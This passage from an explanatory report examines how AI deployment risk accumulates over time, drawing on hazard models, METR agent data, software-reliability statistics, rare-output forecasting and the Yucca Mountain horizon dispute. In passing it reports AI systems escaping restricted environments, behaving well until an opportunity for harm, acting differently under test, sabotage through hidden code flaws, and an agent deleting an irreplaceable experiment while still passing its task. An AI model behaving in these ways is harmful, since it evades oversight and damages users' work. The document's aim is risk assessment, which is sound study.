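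Krueger distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness that occurs anew with each use, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about a fixed fact. Uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether a coin is fair is epistemic. Learning more can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

Many real estimates mix the two. Suppose the system has the same risk p every month, but nobody knows what p is. An assessor might describe this ignorance with a Beta(1,19) distribution, which treats small values of p as more likely than large ones and has an average of 1/20, or 5%. For a given p, the chance of getting through n months is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

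∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ × 19(1 − p)¹⁸ dp = 19/(19 + n)

For 60 months this is 19/79, or 24%, so the risk is 76%.

| What the 5% means | 1 month | 12 months | 60 months | Risk in month 61 if nothing has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new chance every month | 5% | 46% | 95% | 5% |
| An unknown but fixed monthly risk | 5% | 39% | 76% | 1.25% |
| Doubt about a single fact | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The chance of getting through the first month without disaster is 95% in all three cases, so doing so gives an assessor no reason to prefer one case to another. Later months help distinguish the cases, but slowly. The chance of two months without disaster is 90.3% in the first case, 90.5% in the second and 95% in the third. An assessor who began with equal confidence in all three would be 77% confident in the third after 60 months without disaster. Before launch, when the decision has to be made, the same assessor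 would put the five-year risk of disaster at 59%.

In the middle case, the estimated risk for the next month falls from 5% at launch to 3.1% after a quiet year. The estimate falls because the quiet months make high values of p less plausible, not because the system has become safer.

The agent in the running example has a 0.9% chance of disaster over 90 days. If each task is a new chance of disaster, the risk over ten years is 31%. If the rate is fixed but unknown, with the same kind of distribution, the ten-year risk is 27%. If the 0.9% reflects uncertainty about whether the agent has a flaw that would cause a disaster within the first 90 days or never, the ten-year risk is also 0.9%. The agent meets its 1% limit over ten years only in this last case.

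### Independence and the risk at launch

People who replied to Krueger pointed out that risk accumulates when failures in different periods are independent, and that this can happen even when the uncertainty is epistemic. One imagined a well-meaning system that fails on 1% of possible questions. The set of questions it fails on is fixed, but a user who doesn't know which ones they are takes a new chance with each new question. After 100 unrelated questions, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

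Uncertainty about which model is right can also raise the total. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the 5% concerns a single fact and 10% confident that it is a new chance every month. The five-year risk is then 14%, nearly three times the 5% for a single fact.

Another reply came from someone who maintains computer systems for a living. In that work, most of the danger comes when engineers first switch on new hardware or release new code. If AI systems are similar, nearly all of the 5% risk comes soon after launch, and running the system for years adds little.

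Krueger agreed that this was possible, but still gave a lot of weight to a less reassuring model, in which an advanced system is not dangerous at first but has a roughly constant chance of becoming dangerous in each second it runs, for example by escaping from a restricted environment or having a critical insight. One respondent advised him to estimate the chance that the system ever becomes dangerous instead, arguing that people have better intuitions about that than about risk per second. Krueger defended using a rate because some systems might become dangerous only after a very long time, operators may want to run a system only briefly, and a distant danger leaves time to prepare.

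### Why a hazard may fall, stay level or rise

Engineers often describe a changing hazard with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ). Here s sets the time scale, and the hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays level if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. If the risk in the first month is 5%, the risk over a year is 20% for k = 0.6, 46% for k = 1 and 88% for k = 1.5.

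An AI system's hazard may fall as its developer fixes early faults and bans the most dangerous users. It may stay level if the mix of tasks and the safeguards don't change. It can also rise if customers connect the model to more important systems or check its work less carefully, even though the model itself doesn't wear out like a pump.

Attackers can suddenly raise the hazard. Suppose someone publishes a way around the running agent's safeguards, and its hazard is 100 times higher for the week it takes the developer to respond. The risk over the year rises from 3.6% to 10%, and that one week contributes about twice as much hazard as the rest of the year.

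Updates can keep the risk adding up by bringing in new faults. The earlier agent whose hazard dropped from 0.0004 to 0.00001 a day after 30 days had a risk of 1.5% over a year. If an update every 30 days brought in as many new faults as the launch did, the hazard would never fall, and the risk over the year would be 14%. Risk that comes from doubt about a single fact can also add up if the model is replaced, because the fact may differ for each version. If the developer replaced the running agent every 90 days, and each version brought an independent 0.9% risk, the ten-year risk would be 31% again.

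### Half-lives and task length

The best data on how AI agents' failures build up come from METR's tests of agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human would take. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps and failing any step meant failing the task.

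If the hazard rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. His curve fitted the data on 170 tasks about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so the predicted success rate at 12 hours was 6%, but the actual rate was above 20%.

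In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A Weibull curve fitted to METR's data had k below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The two assumptions give very different results at high levels of reliability. For example, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would be 99% reliable on tasks of about nine minutes if the hazard were constant, but only on tasks of about 30 seconds if k were 0.6.

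METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the task length for 99% success about 20 times higher, so Ord calls these figures deeply uncertain. In METR (2026), a researcher who co-wrote the original study says that nobody can estimate them from the existing tasks. Doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

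Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, raises the more basic objection that the curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow any one task as it gets longer. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one, and half of all tasks are easy. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. The same effect appears in the middle case of the table above, where an unknown but fixed risk looked like a falling one.

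Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. In this example, the agent passes the same one-hour task twice in a row with probability (0.9² + 0.5²)/2, or 53%, which is also its chance of passing a two-hour task once. The two figures match whenever the hazard within each task is constant and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Two passes at one hour would be less likely than one pass at two hours if hazards fell within tasks, and more likely if hazards rose.

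Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. In the older release, the test rejected a falling or level average hazard for all five leading models. The results were weaker in the newer release. The test rejected a falling or level hazard for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test with runs from different batches, but for none of ten models when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with human testers.

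The test also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, which researchers cannot check with these data. If it isn't, the result may only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. To check this, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Whether errors are independent

An agent that passes a task once will probably pass it again. According to figures from Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. They call the assumption that runs are independent, given only the length of the task, "certainly wrong". Because an agent's ability to do a particular task is largely fixed, repeating the task adds less risk than it would if the runs were independent. This reduction doesn't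 apply when a customer keeps giving the agent new tasks.

Errors within a long task also cluster. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. If errors were independent, the models' success rate on single jobs would imply that they complete 41% of the 20-job chains. They completed 74%, excluding two groups of chains with many tasks that no model completed. Part of the gap arises because the scoring checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. The rest may arise because a model that succeeds at the early jobs in a chain tends to succeed at the later ones too.

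*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes individual steps in 2,518 agent runs. In software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. At the software rates, about 43% of 28-step runs would contain no wrong step, compared with 25% if the same number of errors occurred independently.

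These frequencies don't prove that one error causes the next, since a hard task could cause both. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so earlier mistakes did cause later ones. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history but got worse after a faulty one. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, so the hazard doesn't have to rise in this way.

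Whether the risk keeps adding up also depends on how often agents recover from mistakes. After a first mistake, the software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied solved the task 72% of the time, often because they noticed the error when a test failed. Agents in the terminal tasks, which gave less useful feedback, did so only 19% of the time.

The timing of visible failures can also mislead about when the danger arises. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure appeared was 67% of the run. An observer who recorded only the visible failures would conclude that the end of a run was the dangerous part. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure, but the agents usually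 ignored it.

### From failed tasks to disasters

Failing a task is different from causing a disaster, because most failed tasks do little harm beyond the wasted time, and an agent can do great damage while completing a task. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. Three quarters were irreversible, and some of the 65 occurred in runs that counted as solved. One agent ran out of disk space while building a software project, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, then finished the project and passed.

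As an agent becomes more capable, its rate of failed tasks can fall while its rate of disasters rises, because it may also get better at getting around a restriction or carrying out a harmful plan. METR's data are also most informative about success rates near 50%, whereas the running example concerns one disaster in ten billion tasks.

The length of a task is also different from the age of a deployment. An agent could become more error-prone during each task and still have the same chance of disaster per task in its tenth year as on its first day. It could also become more reliable during each task while attackers made the whole service more dangerous every month. The studies are good evidence that errors are not independent, but they don't measure how the risk of disaster changes over months or years.

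### Weeks without a major incident

If the risk partly reflects doubt about whether a system is dangerous, that doubt should shrink as the system runs without causing harm. METR used this argument in early 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities.

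How much those weeks should count depends on how likely they would have been if the model were dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and let q be the chance of four quiet weeks if it does. A model without the flaw is certain to have four quiet weeks. Afterwards, the chance that the flaw exists is

0.05q/(0.05q + 0.95)

If the flaw would very probably have caused a visible incident by then, so q is 10%, the chance falls to 0.5%. If the flaw causes a disaster once every ten years on average, q is 99.2% and the chance falls only to 4.96%. If it needs a trigger that has not yet occurred, or does damage that takes months to appear, q is 100% and the chance stays at 5%.

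The agent in the running example would have a 99.7% chance of getting through four weeks without a disaster. An agent 100 times as dangerous would still have a 76% chance, despite a 97% chance of causing a disaster within a year. Statisticians can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from a period without failures, but four weeks would give a bound far too high to support a 1% limit on the risk over a year.

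The argument also assumes that people would notice an incident. Two of the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered, hidden weaknesses in code and corrupted training data for future models, could go unnoticed for far longer than a few weeks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* describes minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and concludes that similar problems might remain undetected. The first two organisations that Anthropic contacted about its models' break-ins later that year had not noticed anything. Krueger said of his own argument that a system might behave well until it had a good opportunity to do harm, in which case safe and dangerous systems would both be likely to start quietly.

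Public use is better evidence about what the model can do. METR criticised Anthropic for relying mainly on a small survey of its own staff to show that Opus 4.6's ability to act autonomously was limited. Over several weeks, a large number of customers try a model on far more kinds of work than any survey covers, and many would be eager to publicise a surprising new ability. The absence of such reports is a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic badly underestimated the model, at least for abilities that ordinary customers would try to use.

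## How far evidence from short tests reaches

A run of tasks without a disaster puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If an agent completes n tasks, each with the same independent chance p of disaster, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the agent in the running example works for four weeks, or 28 million tasks, without a disaster, the upper bound on its disaster rate is about one in nine million tasks. An agent at that bound would average 39 disasters a year. Supporting the assumed rate of one in ten billion takes 30 billion tasks without a disaster, or 82 years at a million tasks a day. If one disaster occurs in that time, it takes 47 billion tasks, or 130 years.

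The rule also gives the length of clean run needed to support a risk limit over a given horizon. A 1% limit allows an average of about 0.01 disasters within the horizon, and the 95% bound allows an average of 3 within the clean run, so the clean run must be about 300 times as long as the horizon. Supporting a 1% limit over one day takes about 300 clean days, and supporting the same limit over 90 days takes about 74 clean years.

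The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would pass a test of that length less than one time in 20. This is different from a 95% probability that the agent's rate is below the bound, which also depends on how likely the agent was to be safe before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that the two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people commonly base decisions on either.

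### The limits set out in 1993

Two papers from 1993 applied this reasoning to software whose failure could kill people, such as the programs that control an aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means it runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear if testers ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. A good estimate would require far more than one failure.

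Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They estimated that, if the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the level aviation needs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

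They allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely in service but can run quickly in a test. If a system handles one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A flight computer already handles ten or more inputs a second in service, so its testers save no time this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean test says about the future. Suppose an observer starts in complete ignorance, treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability exp(−λt₀), so after a clean test of that length the observer gives each rate this weight. The chance of another t clean hours is then

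∫₀^∞ exp(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ ÷ ∫₀^∞ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For a 99% chance, the failure-free test must be 99 times as long as the period ahead, so the agent in the running example would need 24 years without a failure to support a 1% limit on its chance of failing over 90 days. Under the rule of three, it would need about three times as long. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble over how to represent ignorance, but say this could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

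An observer with good reasons to trust the system can justify more confidence, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test. In one of their examples, an engineer needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe that the system meets the target before the test begins.

A developer's earlier successes are limited evidence that its next system will be safe. If all n systems built with a development method have been safe, and the observer initially knew nothing about the method, the chance that the next system is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the eleventh has a 92% chance of being safe. Even this figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

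They objected that nobody could show in advance that a complex program met aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. They did not think the limit itself was unreasonable.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier argument and found it still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt was now whether the test set-up and the means of judging each result could be trusted. They also denied having proposed any fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which no claim could be credible. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence can be collected about it.

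### From test drives to confidence bootstrapping

The same problem arose with self-driving cars in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers, who cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. As Strigini (2021) recounts, the answer, which again follows from the rule of three, was 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars would cover that distance in five months at the same speed, but by then the public would already have borne the risk that the test was meant to measure.

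Researchers at City, University of London, have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to use other evidence without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior that describes how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test, and few assessors can justify one in detail. The conservative method needs only one or two statements that the assessor can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among those that fit the statements. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report that the 275 million miles fall to 69 million for an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target.

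Even a small chance that a safety claim is wrong can account for most of the predicted risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system whose developers claim one accident in ten million missions. If there is a 10% chance that they are wrong and the true figure is one in 100, the overall chance of an accident on the next mission is about one in 1,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Missions without accidents then lower this estimate, because a rate of one in 100 would soon produce an accident.

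Bishop and colleagues turn this into a rule for expanding the use of a new system, which they call confidence bootstrapping. A small amount of confidence justifies a small amount of operation, and if that goes well, it justifies more. Let P be the assessor's initial confidence that the system has no dangerous fault at all. The system has run without a mishap for an amount of operation T, and the assessor wants the risk over a further amount kT. If the system does have a fault, the assessor need not say how bad it is. Write x for the chance that the faulty system would have survived the period so far. The chance of a mishap in the next period is

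(1 − P)x(1 − xᵏ) ÷ (P + (1 − P)x)

and the assessor uses the value of x that makes this largest. A very dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a barely dangerous one would probably survive the next period too, so the worst case lies in between. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the worst x is about 0.7 and the risk is 6%. Ten clean months would then support about a 94% chance of another 50.

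For a 1% limit, the length of further use that a clean record can justify depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. After 90 clean days, an assessor who began 96% sure could allow another 90 days, one who began 86% sure could allow 18 days, and one who began 53% sure could allow only 3.6 days. These periods grow in proportion to the clean record. An assessor with no initial confidence could not justify any further use, however long the clean record.

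The calculation is of little help for the first period, when there is no record to use. Before launch, the worst-case risk is 1 − P, which is 4% for the most confident of the three assessors, so that assessor would need other evidence to meet a 1% limit even for a day. But the total risk cannot exceed 1 − P over any horizon, because a system without a dangerous fault never fails in this model.

Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the period that the record can support. The horizon is measured in use, so it covers less calendar time when use is growing. If k is 5, the record supports five times as much future use as past use. With a fixed number of vehicles, two clean months therefore support another ten. If a factory adds the same number of vehicles every month, total use grows with the square of time, and the horizon is √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the time elapsed.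 In one of their examples, a manufacturer quadruples production after five years, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and doesn't recover until year eight.

If the agent's traffic doubled every six months, so would its accumulated use. An assessor with k = 1 could then never justify a claim about more than the next six months, even after many years without a failure.

This reasoning rests on strong assumptions. Each use must carry the same chance of a mishap, independently of the others, and neither the system nor the way people use it can change. The initial confidence that the system has no dangerous fault must be justified, and a single mishap caused by the design would refute that claim and invalidate the calculation. Bishop and colleagues expect the method to suit a few vehicles doing a well-understood job in a protected place, such as trucks in a mine. They see much more restricted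 uses for it with cars on public roads, where nobody can expect a complete absence of dangerous faults. A general-purpose AI agent resembles these cars more than the mine trucks.

Other work from this line of research relaxes some of the assumptions:

- *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for tests that are not independent.
- *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) carries evidence over to new driving conditions. In its example, confidence starts at 80%, and 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions raise it to 84%. Adding 1,000 from the old conditions brings it to about 90%, and further old evidence adds very little.
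- Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine records that show when a safety monitor failed but omit whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. Even an assessor who tries to use such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Carrying evidence over matters most for AI developers, who replace their models every few months.

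### Forecasting from near misses

Under the rule of three, a passed test counts the same whether the model was far from failing or passed by luck. Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Their basic measure is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, it will usually pass a single test, but the request still has an elicitation probability of 0.1%.

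Asking a model the same question many times is a slow way to measure how often it gives a rare harmful answer. In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence for each topic and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the model and can measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling, but it leaves out every other wording of the same harmful answer.

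The forecasts cover two main quantities for a large number of queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among those queries. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once.

The forecast uses only the ten most dangerous queries in the test set. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For each of the ten, the researchers take the share of test queries that score at least as high, and plot the logarithm of this share against the score. They fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to a share of 1/n to estimate the score of the worst query among n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The upper tails of many distributions approach a shape called the Gumbel distribution, for which this plot is very nearly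 straight.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in queries divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a forecast probability of 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries, and repeating the step gives 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A tester who asked the 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no failure.

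To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to make each forecast, then compared it with the actual result over far more queries. The models in the main test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024 and now several generations old. The baseline assumed that all the scores were normally distributed, so its forecasts depended on ordinary queries as well as extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

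| Misuse forecast | Straight-line method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The new method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. This improvement is valuable because low forecasts give false reassurance. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value.

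An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts that are usually good but occasionally off by that much are useful for finding weak spots, but they are a poor basis for a 1% limit.

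The method did well in two more realistic tests. In one, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In the other, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The researchers caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

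The forecasts in these experiments covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. At that ratio, a test of 1,000 tasks would cover one day of use for the agent in the running example. A 90-day horizon would require extrapolating 90 times further, and a ten-year horizon 3,650 times further. Jones and colleagues think the line could hold for billions of queries, but checking this directly would cost too much.

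They also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. But attackers adapt to a model's defences and customers find new uses for it, so real queries can come to differ from the test queries. The assumption would also fail if the model acted differently when it recognised a test. As one remedy, they suggest continuing to measure the model during deployment and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The operator would then update the horizon as evidence came in, much as in confidence bootstrapping, but using near misses as well as the absence of accidents.

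### Multiplying a failure rate by the volume of use

For failures that are common enough to count, the rate-times-volume method introduced earlier is simpler. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (February 2026), Keita Broadwater applied it to GPT-4o and three smaller models. The test used 90 prompts, five for each of 18 kinds of risk, from fraud to weapons. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at the least random setting and fewer times at two more random settings. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the answers.

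With only three answers per prompt, the open models Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 answers per prompt, they were far apart, but how far depended on what counted as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma, per 100,000 answers | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
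| Also failing to refuse clearly | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent text | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

In 14% of its answers, Gemma avoided a harmful request without explicitly refusing it. GPT-OSS rarely did that, but 6% of its answers were gibberish. Neither problem is the same as giving harmful instructions, so the first row is the relevant one for a developer worried about a disaster. GPT-OSS comes out safer in every row, but the gap between the models more than quadruples from the narrowest ratio to the widest.

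The labels are also uncertain. Broadwater checked 100 of them by hand. Even if all 100 were right, by the rule of three up to 3% of all the labels could still be wrong, which is more than GPT-OSS's rate of harmful content.

Repetition also gives precise results only for the prompts in the test. Each model's 9,000 answers cover just 90 prompts. Even a random sample of 90 real requests could miss a type that made up 3% of traffic, and these prompts were chosen to probe risks. The failure rate should therefore be multiplied by the number of similar requests, not by the number of all requests. If one query in 1,000 is of this kind, 100,000 ordinary queries would produce about 20 failures from Gemma on the broad definition, instead of 19,504. Broadwater presents multiplying failure rate by volume as a first approximation for fixed conditions, which leaves out correlated failures and changes in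 how people use the model.

Such testing is surprisingly cheap. Broadwater puts the cost of 11,250 answers, including labelling, at about 95 cents. At that price, the 30 billion clean tasks in the running example would cost around $2.5 million, which a large developer could afford. Real agent tasks are much longer and more expensive, but the main obstacle, which Littlewood and Strigini described in 2011, is judging the answers accurately enough. A labeller that raised a false alarm once in 10,000 answers would flag three million of the 30 billion, and someone would have to check whether any of those were real failures. The test tasks would also have to include the rare situations that cause disasters, in the right proportions.

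### When the horizon follows the evidence

Every method here supports claims about a short horizon more easily than claims about a long one. The table shows how long the agent would need to operate without a disaster, at constant traffic, to support a 1% limit.

| Horizon | Rule of three, 95% bound | Starting from ignorance | Bootstrapping, 53% initial confidence | Bootstrapping, 96% initial confidence |
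|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 300 days | 99 days | 25 days | 1 day |
| 90 days | 74 years | 24 years | 6 years | 90 days |
| One year | 300 years | 99 years | 25 years | 1 year |
| Ten years | 3,000 years | 990 years | 250 years | 10 years |

Only the last column is practical for a horizon of 90 days or more, and in that column nearly all the assurance comes from what the assessor believed before the agent started work.

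A developer may therefore be tempted to choose a period that the evidence can cover. After 300 days without a disaster, it could correctly report a 95% upper bound of 1% on the risk for the next day. An agent at that bound would have a 59% chance of causing a disaster within 90 days and a 97% chance within a year. If the developer intends to run the agent for a year, the people exposed would learn very little about their risk from the one-day figure, even though it is accurate.

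A short horizon still suits a developer who will review the agent at the end of each period and can withdraw it. If customers will depend on the agent for years and nobody plans to withdraw it, the lack of evidence about those years is part of the risk. The developer should then report the longer-term risk as unknown.

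## Whether a short period misses harm that comes late or cannot be undone

Every assessment covers the period in which the system runs and the period in which the assessor counts the resulting harm. If both periods end on the same day, the assessment can cover everything the system does and still miss most of the harm, because that harm comes later.

Suppose two agents each run for 90 days. The first is the agent in the running example, with a hazard of 0.0001 a day, and its disasters are visible at once. The second writes software and has a 0.0003 chance each day of leaving a flaw that causes a disaster 200 days later. An assessor who stops counting on day 90 finds a 0.9% chance of disaster for the first agent and zero for the second. The correct figure for the second is 2.7%, which the assessor would find only by counting disasters through day 290.

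Letting the agents run longer doesn't remove the error, because the count for the second agent always lags by 200 days. If the assessor counts disasters up to the present, the second agent looks safer until day 300, although it is three times as dangerous from the start.

### Ten thousand years at Yucca Mountain

US regulators faced this problem with nuclear waste. In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert, the only candidate site for burying the country's spent reactor fuel. One radioactive component of this waste, neptunium-237, has a half-life of over two million years, and metal containers and the surrounding rock would delay any leak for thousands of years. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the dispute over how far ahead to look.

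A 1992 law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set radiation limits "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995 the Academy reported that the site's geology would be stable enough to assess for about a million years. It also found that people might not face the highest risk until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial. It found no scientific basis for ending the assessment at 10,000 years, and advised judging the repository at the time of greatest risk within the million years.

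The EPA's 2001 rule still limited the dose only for the first 10,000 years. During that period, a hypothetical person living near the site could receive at most 15 millirem a year, about a twentieth of the average American's natural background dose. The Department of Energy, which would build the repository, also had to calculate and publish the peak dose after 10,000 years, but the rule set no limit on it. A repository that leaked nothing for 10,000 years and then exposed people nearby to 1,000 millirem a year would have met the dose limit.

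The EPA's main argument for the 10,000-year cut-off was that projections over hundreds of thousands of years were too unreliable to decide whether to license a repository. The Department of Energy agreed, calling a much longer period "unworkable". The EPA also pointed out that it already used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous waste and in its general rules for nuclear waste, and that many other countries' programmes used the same period. It added that a shorter period would focus attention on things engineers can control, such as the containers.

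In July 2004 the court struck down the 10,000-year period because Congress had told the EPA to act consistently with the Academy's advice, and the agency had rejected that advice. Publishing the later doses was not enough, since no limit applied to them. The EPA also cited the Academy's view that nobody can predict human activity more than a few hundred years ahead. The court replied that the Academy had known this and still rejected the cut-off. The EPA's argument would also have ruled out its own 10,000-year period.

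The court based its decision on the wording of the 1992 law and did not decide whether 10,000 years was unreasonable in itself. It said the case might have been very different if the EPA had started from the time of peak dose and then adjusted for policy concerns.

The agency then extended the standard to a million years, with a looser limit after the first 10,000. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) gives the history of the change:

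| Version | First 10,000 years | From 10,000 to 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | 15 millirem a year | Dose calculated, no limit |
| 2005 proposal | 15 millirem a year | 350 millirem a year, judged by the median |
| 2008 final rule | 15 millirem a year | 100 millirem a year, judged by the mean |

These are yearly limits, so nobody adds up the doses over the whole period. The period only determines how long the limits apply.

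The EPA loosened the later limit because uncertainty grows with time. It based its proposed 350 millirem on the difference in natural background radiation between a town near the site and Colorado. Many commenters objected that this was far above any earlier standard and unfair to future generations. The final limit of 100 millirem equals what international bodies recommend for a person's total exposure above natural background, excluding medical treatment, so one repository could use up the whole allowance.

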